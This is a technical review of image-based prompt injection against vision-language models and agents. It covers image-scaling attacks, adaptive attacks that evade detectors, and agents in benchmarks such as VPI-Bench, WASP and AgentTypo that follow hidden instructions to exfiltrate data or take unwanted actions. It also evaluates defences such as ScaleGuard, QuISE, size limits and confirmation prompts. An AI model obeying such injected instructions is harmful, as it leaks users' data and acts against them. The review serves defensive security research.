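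Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) repeated the tests with more scaling algorithms in *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* and found that some of these results did not hold. They also introduced new detectors. Two look for frequency peaks only where the known scaling ratio predicts them, and another compares the image before and after repair with the median filter. Half of the test images were clean, so guessing would score 50%.

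| Detector | Accuracy, whole picture replaced | Accuracy, small patch replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the predicted peaks (new) | 100% | 81.0% |
| Strength at the predicted peaks (new) | 99.9% | 89.8% |
| Median filter and compare (new) | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Shrink, enlarge and compare (*Decamouflage*) | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Darkest-pixel filter (*Decamouflage*) | 85.2% | 49.8% |
| Count of bright points (*Decamouflage*) | 50.0% | 50.0% |

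Counting bright points scored 98.9% in the original study. The 2023 paper attributes the method's later failure to ordinary photos that also contain bright points, such as those showing a car's radiator grille. Such photos should have caused false alarms, but the paper reports none. An accuracy of 50% without false alarms means that the detector missed every attack, which the explanation doesn't account for.

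The second column of results probably matters more for prompt injection. In those tests, the replaced patch covered 225 of the 50,176 pixels in the shrunken image, less than half a percent, and most of the detectors did no better than guessing. A short instruction in the corner of a large picture might cover a similarly small share.

Even the best result in that column would be difficult to use. With equal numbers of clean and attack images,

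accuracy = ½ × (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate).

The detector that measures peak strength was 89.8% accurate with a false alarm rate of 1.07%, so it detected about 81% of the attacks. Suppose a service receives a million images a day and 100 of them are attacks. The detector would catch about 81 of these and also flag about 10,700 harmless images. Fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real. The service would have too many alarms for staff to check, and rejecting every flagged image would annoy many customers.

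The detectors based on frequency peaks also failed against an attacker who knew about them. When the attacker added decoy peaks to whole pictures, the distance-measuring detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 61.9%, and the hidden picture still fooled the classifier 99.3% of the time. For small patches, accuracy fell to 33%. The altered images lost some brightness and contrast, but their content stayed recognisable.

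Quiring and colleagues conclude that detectors comparing the pixels directly withstand such attackers "by design", and recommend using both kinds of detector together. They argue that enlarging an image uses every pixel, so an attacker has nowhere to hide a picture that shrinking has already revealed. They also rely on the earlier filter tests, but did not attack these detectors themselves. Their argument seems right for an attacker who hides a whole picture, but they excluded a different kind of attack, published a year earlier, that doesn't need a second picture.

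### Attacks on the scaler and the classifier together

The excluded attack is the main objection to add-on defences. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz, 2022) combines image scaling with adversarial examples, which are images with small changes calculated to make a classifier give the wrong label. The attacker places these changes in the pixels that the scaler weights most heavily, instead of planting a recognisable picture, so the full-size image needs less alteration to produce the same error.

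The attacker could only submit images and receive labels. The table shows how often two existing search methods succeeded with 20,000 queries per image and the same strict limit on visible change, adjusted for image size. The scaler reduced the larger images from 672 to 224 pixels square.

| What the attacker exploited | HSJ method | Sign-OPT method |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 53.0% | 51.6% |
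| Classifier and unprotected scaler | 90.0% | 86.3% |
| Classifier and scaler with median filter | 67.0% | 59.4% |

With the HSJ method, exploiting the unprotected scaler added 37 percentage points to the success rate. The median filter cut that gain to 14 points.

Blocking the original attack wasn't enough because hiding a picture requires large changes in pixel values, while an adversarial example requires only small ones. A median filter resists large changes very well but small ones hardly at all. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels have brightness values of 100, 102, 104 and so on up to 116. Their median is 108. To raise it to 200, an attacker has to change five of the pixels by at least 84 each, but to raise it to 110, they only have to change one pixel by 2.

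The three *Decamouflage* detectors have a similar weakness. They check for a large difference between two versions of an image or for strong regular traces, and the combined attack produces neither. In the shrink-and-enlarge test, attack and clean images got indistinguishable scores. These detectors and the median filter are four of the five defences that Gao and colleagues tested.

The random filter was the exception. Averaged over its random choices, it gives every pixel in the window equal weight, much as area averaging does, so no pixels are especially useful to the attacker. But it changed the labels of up to 11% of unaltered images in the 2020 tests. Gao and colleagues therefore recommend scaling algorithms that are robust by design, although switching can require changing other software or retraining the model.

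Their results also show how a weak test can make a defence seem better than it is. The HSJ method succeeded only 34% of the time before they adapted it to the median filter, compared with 53% when attacking the classifier alone. Stopping there would have suggested that the filter protected both the classifier and the scaler.

This objection has limits, because even a perfect scaler leaves the classifier open to ordinary adversarial examples. The fairest test of a scaling defence is therefore whether it removes the extra advantage that scaling gives the attacker. The experiments also measured wrong labels, which is a different task from making a VLM carry out a written instruction. But the general lesson should apply to VLMs too, since a developer who tests each step separately can miss an attack that uses several at once.

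### Hidden text in VLMs

The safer kernels help much less against hidden text. Zhao and colleagues tested five generic transformations on 100 of their attack images, using the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 68% of the images.

| Transformation | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Area averaging | 67% |
| Median filter | 67% |
| JPEG compression, then area averaging | 69% |
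| Blur | 67% |
| Random masking | 68% |

All five transformations preserve the coarse structure that probably contains the text in these images, so the result doesn't contradict the 2020 tests. Developers should still use area averaging, but they shouldn't expect it to stop this kind of image.

Zhao and colleagues' own defence, ScaleGuard, compares the text a model reads in the 512-pixel image with the text it reads in nine smaller versions, made at three sizes with three scaling algorithms. ScaleGuard rejects the image if text is absent from the large version but appears consistently in the small ones. The researchers set its thresholds on 30 attack and 30 clean images and tested it on other images.

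| | Attack images | Success without ScaleGuard | Success with ScaleGuard | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker unaware of ScaleGuard | 70 | 61.4% | 24.3% | 0 of 70 |
| After one round of adaptation | 40 | 42.5% | 15.0% | 0 of 40 |

The first attack worked on 43 images without ScaleGuard and on 17 with it. That is a large improvement for a defence that doesn't require retraining the model, but about two in five of the attacks that worked without ScaleGuard still succeeded.

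The adapted attack seems less dangerous than the original, with or without ScaleGuard. This is only mildly reassuring because the adaptation was weak, as the researchers retrained their image generator only once, on eight images that had evaded the detector. A determined attacker would keep retraining and might well find images that ScaleGuard misses more often.

The absence of false alarms is also weak evidence. If ScaleGuard wrongly rejected 4% of clean images, it would have about a 6% chance of rejecting none of the 70. The second group of 40 adds little, because it used some of the same scenes and may consist of the same clean images. Both groups were clean versions of the attack scenes, so nobody knows how ScaleGuard would handle maps, posters or screenshots with several sizes of text.

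Under the stricter exact-match judge, ScaleGuard cut the original attack's success rate from 15.7% to 5.7% and the adapted attack's from 17.5% to 7.5%. The second reduction is from seven images to three, which could easily be chance.

ScaleGuard also has to process ten versions of every image, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how long this takes. The nine small versions together contain about as many pixels as the large one, so the extra image data need not add much computation. Ten readings could still cause a noticeable delay. For larger uploads, a developer would have to choose and test new sizes.

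ScaleGuard tests for disagreement between sizes, so it isn't designed to reject an instruction that the model can read at every size. As models get better at reading full-size images, more hidden text may be readable at every size. Developers need a defence against the words themselves to handle such text.

### Switching off a model's response to text

One defence against misleading text in images is to make the model worse at reading. Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) did this to CLIP in *Dyslexify*. Attention heads are small components that move information between parts of an image. The researchers found heads that focus on written text and stopped them from contributing to CLIP's summary of the whole image. They switched heads off one at a time and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. No model lost more than about a tenth of its heads.

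The five modified models gained 11.9 to 16.6 points of accuracy on RTA-100, a set of real photos with misleading words, and 16.7 to 22.1 points on photos with added digital text. Accuracy on ordinary photos mostly changed by less than one point, and the largest loss was 1.7 points, on photos of aircraft. In a version of CLIP for detecting skin cancer, false labels had lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and the defence recovered up to 19 points.

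The small loss on ordinary photos doesn't show how much worse the models get at tasks that depend on reading, such as finding the total on an invoice. Hufe and colleagues call the modified models "dyslexic" and recommend them where manipulation is a bigger concern than text recognition. They could be suitable for classifying skin cancer, but are unlikely to work well in a document assistant, which has to read text.

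The gains may not carry over to full VLMs either. Dyslexify protects only the summary, while models such as LLaVA also receive information about each part of the image, and text can reach the language model that way. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also say that testing an adaptive attack wasn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients, the usual method, to improve a piece of text. This argument isn't very convincing, because an attacker can try many words, fonts and positions and keep the ones that work.

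### Replacing suspicious words

*QuISE* (August 2026) edits the image without changing the model. The model first picks out text that might influence its answer to the user's question. Software then makes two copies of the image and replaces that text with a different irrelevant word in each. If the model gives the same valid answer to both copies, QuISE uses that answer. Otherwise, it keeps the answer to the original image.

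The researchers chose replacement over blurring after comparing the two on 600 attacked images. Changing only the text's appearance, such as by blurring, rotating or shrinking it, raised average accuracy from 57% to 65%. Changing or removing the text's content raised it to 87%, close to the 89% on clean images.

They then tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked images for each of four VLMs:

| Model | Accuracy under attack | With QuISE | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
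|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.8% | 73.3% | 75.0% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5 | 33.2% | 63.4% | 70.3% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7% | 85.8% | 67.9% | 0.8% |

Asking the model to check for suspicious text before answering was much less effective. It corrected 19% to 29% of the errors and made 2% to 13% of the correct answers wrong.

The last column in the table makes QuISE look safer than it would be for a document assistant, because the column covers attacked images that the model had already answered correctly. On clean images whose questions require reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its usual score with QuISE. QuISE can't distinguish in advance between a word that is an attack and one that is the answer, so if a user asks for the total on an invoice, it might replace the amount.

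The two-copy rule limits this damage. With only one edited copy, the model kept 40% of its usual score. When the answer depends on the replaced text, two copies should usually produce different answers, and QuISE then keeps the original answer. But the model sometimes gives the same wrong answer to both copies, and QuISE then replaces a correct answer with it. On recognition tasks that needed no reading, QuISE replaced no correct answers with wrong ones in 9,006 answers from three models.

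The tests used false labels and misleading words, so they don't show whether QuISE would stop an instruction such as a request to send an email. They also didn't include an attacker who knew about QuISE. Such an attacker might target the first step, since the model under attack also decides which text to replace. A separate model could make that decision, but it might be vulnerable to the same words.

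### Refusing images that are too large

Trail of Bits, whose attack leaked calendar data by combining downscaling with automatic tool approval, recommended that developers limit upload dimensions instead of shrinking images, show users what the model receives, and require confirmation before sensitive tool calls. There appear to be no published measurements of how well any of these defences works against image-scaling attacks, so the case for them rests mostly on how the attacks operate.

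Refusing oversized images avoids the downscaling that scaling attacks depend on. Anthropic's API offers this as an option, and GPT-6 Astra refuses very large images by default.

The drawback is that people often upload large images for good reasons. Under Anthropic's limits, the 12-megapixel photo of a letter from the first section would be rejected on both tiers. Many users would then shrink it themselves or switch to another product. The application might also shrink it automatically before calling the API, which reintroduces the vulnerable step where the vendor can't control it.

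A compromise is to accept images up to twice the model's input width and height and shrink them with area averaging. The attacker then has little room to hide scattered pixels, and users can still upload moderately large images. Neither this compromise nor a strict size limit helps against faint or visible text.

### What a preview achieves when nobody looks

A preview is useful only if it shows exactly what the model receives. For a tiled image, that includes the overview and every tile. For a PDF, it also includes the extracted text, which can run to many pages. If a web browser resizes the preview, it may remove the detail that the user needs to see.

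No published user study appears to have tested whether such previews help people notice an injected instruction. The nearest evidence is the 2020 user study by Quiring and colleagues, but its participants viewed full-size images, not the shrunken versions, and their only task was to identify the contents. The study therefore doesn't measure how many people would check a preview while busy with another task, such as finishing an expense report.

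A better study would give people an ordinary task, such as summarising receipts, and show them the model view without explaining why. Some previews would contain an instruction that isn't in the original, and the researchers would count how many people noticed it and stopped. Until someone does this, developers shouldn't assume that a preview will prevent many attacks, especially after a user has seen hundreds of harmless ones.

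A preview of the image the model receives doesn't prevent an attack when an agent works alone, because nobody is there to look at it. A coding agent, for example, may open dozens of images while its user is asleep. Saving the images as the model received them would still help an investigator afterwards. To stop the attack in time, software has to check the input, either by comparing an image at several sizes, as ScaleGuard does, or by comparing a PDF's text layer with its page images.

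### Confirmation before sensitive actions

Asking the user to confirm an action can work against injections that arrive by any route, including downscaling, faint print or a PDF's text layer, because it controls what the assistant does. But the request has to show what data will be sent and to whom. In the calendar leak, a request that read only "Allow Zapier?" might not have looked suspicious.

Asking the user to confirm sensitive actions doesn't help when the harm requires no such action. If an assistant answers a question with a false invoice total, the user may then make the wrong payment themselves. Confirmation also works poorly when the harmful step looks like part of the job. In DeepKeep's InkJect test, a request to approve file changes would have seemed normal even though one change added a login system for the attacker.

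People who are asked to approve fifty routine actions a day will probably stop reading the requests, and some will turn them off. Confirmation is therefore most useful for a short list of actions that are hard to undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients.

The operator of an unattended agent can make it wait for approval, which defeats much of the purpose of running it unattended, or approve actions in advance, which allowed the calendar leak. Limiting the agent's permissions before it starts is safer. For example, an agent that reads images from strangers could have access to a calendar but no way to send messages outside the company. It might still follow a hidden instruction, but it couldn't email the appointments to the attacker.

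## What existing test suites cover

Public benchmarks for attacks on AI agents mostly test the last steps between upload and harm, which are whether a model obeys words it can read and whether it then uses a tool. VPI-Bench, WASP and AgentTypo's evaluation all put malicious instructions in web pages that an agent then works on. None of them uses an image that looks different to the person and the model. As Zhao and colleagues point out, researchers test most image-borne injections at a single size, so an agent could resist every attack in these benchmarks and still follow an instruction that appears only after downscaling.

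### VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test pages that imitate Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email client. The user asks an agent for something harmless, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses, but the page contains a visible instruction to do something else, such as finding a file of bank details and using it to fill in a form. The instruction appears in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news pages, and in a message on the Messenger and email pages. Cao and colleagues say people would usually notice these attacks, but assume nobody is supervising the agent.

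One benchmark tests two kinds of agent. Computer-use agents work from screenshots and can also run commands and change files. Browser-use agents only operate web pages, and they can read a page's underlying text as well as see how it looks. Three language models vote on whether each agent attempted the malicious task and whether it completed it, so an attack counts as successful only if the agent acts on the malicious instructions, not if it just reads them.

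The headline success rates, up to 51% for computer-use agents and 100% for browser-use agents, come from small groups of cases. The published percentages imply 13 Messenger cases for the 51% and 19 Amazon cases for the 100%, each run three times.

The browser-use results provide little evidence about images, despite the benchmark's name. One browser-use agent ran on DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, and still attempted every malicious task on the Amazon, Booking.com and BBC pages. It must have read the instructions in the pages' text.

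Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran in both kinds of agent, with very different success rates for the attacker:

| Platform | Computer-use agent | Browser-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 31.7% | 100% |
| Booking.com | 36.7% | 98.3% |
| BBC News | 16.7% | 96.5% |
| Messenger | 46.2% | 16.7% |
| Email | 37.2% | 36.7% |

Cao and colleagues credit the lower computer-use rates to protections in Anthropic's computer-use system. But the protected agent did worse on Messenger. The two agents also faced different malicious tasks and had different access to the page's text, so the comparison can't show how much the protections help.

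The user's request can matter even more. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent attempted 96.7% of the malicious tasks in the email client when the user had asked it to reply to messages, but only 16.7% when the user had asked for a summary. The study's reported figure for this model on email, 56.7%, is the average of the two. A company whose assistant does only one of these tasks would learn little from that average.

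### WASP

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker less control. It used copies of the code-sharing site GitLab and the forum Reddit, where the attacker could post only what an ordinary user could, such as an issue or a comment. Evtimov and colleagues object to tests in which the attacker controls a whole page, because someone who controls a shop's checkout form can collect card numbers without hijacking an agent. This objection applies to some extent to VPI-Bench's pop-ups, although Cao and colleagues present those as advertisements, which an outsider might be able to buy.

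WASP has 84 tests per agent and two measures of success. A judge model assesses whether the injection diverted the agent from the user's task, and separate software checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal, such as deleting a project. Across all the agents, attacks diverted the agent in 16% to 86% of tests and achieved the attacker's goal in 0% to 17%. The lowest and highest figures in both ranges come from agents that received only the page's text. The table shows results by type of input and excludes runs with an extra warning about injections, which the researchers tested separately.

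| Agent | Input | Diverted | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Page text | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | Page text and annotated screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| OpenAI o1 | Page text | 85.7% | 16.7% |

GPT-4o was diverted in 27 tests without a screenshot and in 36 with one. The screenshot repeated an instruction that was already in the text, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that words in an image are more persuasive than words in text.

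Some OpenAI models are trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives text returned by tools less authority than the user's request. Evtimov and colleagues could test this defence only on text, because the programming interface available to them didn't accept images in tool messages. Their results therefore don't show whether the defence works against an instruction in a screenshot.

### AgentTypo

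Of the three, *AgentTypo* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant to image attacks, because the attacker's words are in a picture. It uses 77 tasks on classified-advertising, shopping and forum sites, and assumes the attacker can alter only their own content, such as a seller's product photos.

The agent received an annotated screenshot of the page and a caption for each image, which the same model wrote and the agent's software added to the text input. If the captioning step used a larger copy of an image than the screenshot did, it could pick up words too small to read in the screenshot. The experiments don't separate the effects of the screenshot and the captions.

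When the attacker changed only the image, the attack succeeded 45% of the time against GPT-4o and 31% against Claude 3 Opus, with three other models in between. The paper also reports 68% for GPT-4o, but in that test the attacker could also change the agent's text input, and even replace the picture's caption. A seller can usually edit a product description but not a caption written by the buyer's agent, so the 45% figure is the better guide to attacks made through images.

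An attack counted as successful only if it produced the intended result in three separate attempts. That result could be a false answer, such as the wrong email address, or a wrong action, such as choosing to add an item to the cart. The average combines the two, so it doesn't show how often words in a picture made the agent take a wrong action.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the attack currently needs fairly conspicuous text to achieve high success rates. They used software to measure how much the pictures changed and didn't test what people noticed. They say an earlier attack, which used faint pixel patterns, is fragile when software rescales the image, but they didn't vary image size in their own experiments. The models they tested are now several generations old.

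*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2026) reports that injections in interface elements diverted six models in 25% of tasks on average, from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. The benchmark doesn't test attacks that depend on images, since DeepSeek-R1 accepts only text.

### Starting an attack and finishing it

An instruction in an image has to pass several hurdles before it causes harm. Let s be the chance that it survives preprocessing, r the chance that the model then reads it, a the chance that the model starts to follow it, and c the chance that the model finishes. The overall success rate is

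s × r × a × c

where each chance assumes that the instruction passed the earlier hurdles. VPI-Bench and WASP use plain, visible words, so s and r are probably close to 1, and the results mostly measure a and c. An image-scaling attack may have an s near 0 in one product and near 1 in another, which neither benchmark would detect.

How often a model completes an attack after it starts to follow it varies greatly between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 3.7 worked from screenshots in both WASP and VPI-Bench's computer-use tests. In WASP, it achieved the attacker's goal in 3 of the 45 cases in which it was diverted (about 7%). In VPI-Bench, it completed 62% to 97% of the malicious tasks it attempted, depending on the platform.

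Evtimov and colleagues call the low completion rate "security through incompetence", because agents often started on the attacker's task and then made mistakes. The VPI-Bench results suggest that whether agents finish depends heavily on what the attacker asks for. Changing a project's security settings on GitLab can take many correct steps, while sending a message takes only a few. WASP's judge may also have accepted weaker evidence that an agent was diverted than VPI-Bench required to count an attempt.

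WASP's completion rates are a poor guide to current products. The agent running on o1, a reasoning model, completed far more attacks than the others, and newer agents presumably make even fewer mistakes. The web agents that Zhao and colleagues tested behaved harmfully in only about 4% of runs, but that rate could also rise without any change in how well the models interpret images.

### What OWASP, NIST and MITRE name

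OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, released a new edition of its ten main risks for language-model applications in August 2026. Prompt injection is first again. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, the entry covers input that people can't read or see on the rendered page. It now also includes instructions hidden in images, audio and video, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Neither summary mentions image scaling or OCR, though the full list may.

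The ranking is mostly expert opinion. A community vote counted for three-quarters of it, and records of real incidents for one-quarter. Invicti reports that prompt injection would have ranked outside the top ten on the incident data alone, which came from 6,639 classifiable cases. OWASP attributes the low count to successful defences. That may be part of the reason, but the count would also be low if attacks were rare or if victims didn't notice them. An instruction hidden in an image is easy to miss.

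A blog post from Taiwan, *AI 黑魔法（10）* (Vivian, 2026), comes closer to a test plan for preprocessing, though its questions are Vivian's own and not OWASP's. Vivian suggests asking whether a system reads a PDF's text layer, its page images or both, and which version it uses if they conflict. Vivian also suggests asking whether software crops, compresses, rotates or resizes images, and whether users can see what the model received.

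Vivian also describes an attack route that the agent benchmarks don't test. A photo library might pass an image's filename, description and camera metadata to the model along with the pixels. An attacker who controls one of those fields could put an instruction there without changing the picture.

NIST, the US standards agency, and MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, help security teams describe attacks consistently. MITRE ATLAS catalogues methods for attacking AI systems. OWASP (2026) links its list to ATLAS and to NIST's work. Invicti identifies the NIST documents as the AI Risk Management Framework and AI 600-1, which covers generative AI. Invicti's list of nine frameworks doesn't include NIST's separate taxonomy of adversarial machine learning.

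WASP's attack categories don't show which processing stages a team has tested. They come from ATT&CK, MITRE's framework for conventional cyberattacks, and include exfiltration (data theft). The calendar leak that Trail of Bits demonstrated would also count as exfiltration, but its instruction came from a downscaled image, while WASP's came from ordinary posts. A team could therefore mark exfiltration as covered after testing only posts.

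OWASP's list also includes a check that doesn't depend on the attack route. According to HackerDNA, the check comes from software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", which holds that an agent is dangerous if it can access private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The calendar leak met all three conditions, so a reviewer could have flagged that configuration without knowing about image scaling. Neither this check nor a confirmation request would catch a false invoice total.

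### What a system card would need to report

AI companies usually publish a system card, a report on a model's tests and risks, with each major release. Evtimov and colleagues complained in 2025 that many of the benchmarks discussed in these cards aren't public. Outsiders can't rerun those benchmarks or inspect their images. A company may also have run tests that its card doesn't mention.

A single prompt-injection rate in the model card for GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 wouldn't be enough to judge the risk from image preprocessing. A reader would also need to know whether the instructions were in images or in text, whether the test used the finished app or only the model, and, for images, the original sizes and the sizes that reached the model. A rate for computer use might come entirely from visible text in screenshots, as in WASP, in which case it wouldn't measure the risk from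 hidden text.

The card would also have to define success. Sonnet 3.5's success rate on VPI-Bench's Booking.com pages was 12.2% counting only completed malicious tasks, but 17.8% counting attempts as well. A test that counted reading the instruction as success could give a much higher figure for the same agent.

### Coverage by stage

In the table, "not varied" means that images may pass through the stage but the benchmark doesn't attack it or compare different settings. The last column is based on the summaries by HackerDNA and Invicti.

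| Stage | VPI-Bench | WASP | AgentTypo | OWASP's 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied | Not mentioned |
| Downscaling | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied | Not mentioned |
| Cropping and tiling | Not varied | Not varied | Not varied | Not mentioned |
| OCR and text layers | Not tested | Not tested | Captions, but no OCR program or PDFs | Unseen input in general |
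| Treatment of text in images | Tested with screenshots | Tested with screenshots, for some agents | Tested with altered pictures | Images named as a route |
| Tool use | Tested to completion | Tested to completion | Tested as the agent's chosen action | Separate entry on excessive agency |

Researchers have built specialised tests for some of the stages the agent benchmarks leave out. Zhao and colleagues' 300 images test downscaling, CrackedPDFs tests whether software can find hidden instructions in text layers, and SCAM tests false labels in photos. Only Zhao and colleagues' study also tests how an agent behaves, as CrackedPDFs and SCAM cover only detection or recognition.

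No public benchmark appears to trace a hidden instruction from an upload to a completed action in a finished product. Trail of Bits did this by hand for the calendar leak but did not report a success rate.

### Why testing only the API misses faults in the app

None of the three benchmarks tested a finished consumer assistant. AgentTypo connected public APIs to a research framework. VPI-Bench used two open-source agent frameworks, and WASP ran Claude in Anthropic's reference implementation, which is sample code for developers. These tests may include the model vendor's own resizing, but they leave out any processing a company's app does before sending the image to the model.

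Suppose a company's expenses app uses GPT-6 Astra. A tester sends the 3,024 × 4,032-pixel letter from the first section directly to OpenAI's API, with a second message hidden in its fine detail. At the default setting, the model receives the image at full size, so the hidden message never appears and the test passes.

The app, however, saves money by shrinking each side of the image to a quarter of its original length, which produces a 756 × 1,008 copy. If the app's resizing code uses a narrow kernel, the hidden message can appear in the copy. OpenAI then receives what looks like an ordinary small image and passes it to the model unchanged. The API test was accurate for the image it used, but the app would send a different one.

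The app also determines how a document is processed. In Liu and Ming's tests, Gemini's web chat failed only on the longest PDF, and testing Gemini 3's API alone wouldn't have revealed that.

Testing only the API can also make a product look more vulnerable than it is. Cao and colleagues describe Anthropic protections that include a defence in the agent framework, separate from the model's training. An API test without that framework does not test that defence.

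A test of the finished app doesn't show whether an attack failed because preprocessing removed it or because the model read it and refused. Testers can tell the two apart if the app saves the exact image and text it sends to the API. They can then send the same input directly and ask the model what the input says.
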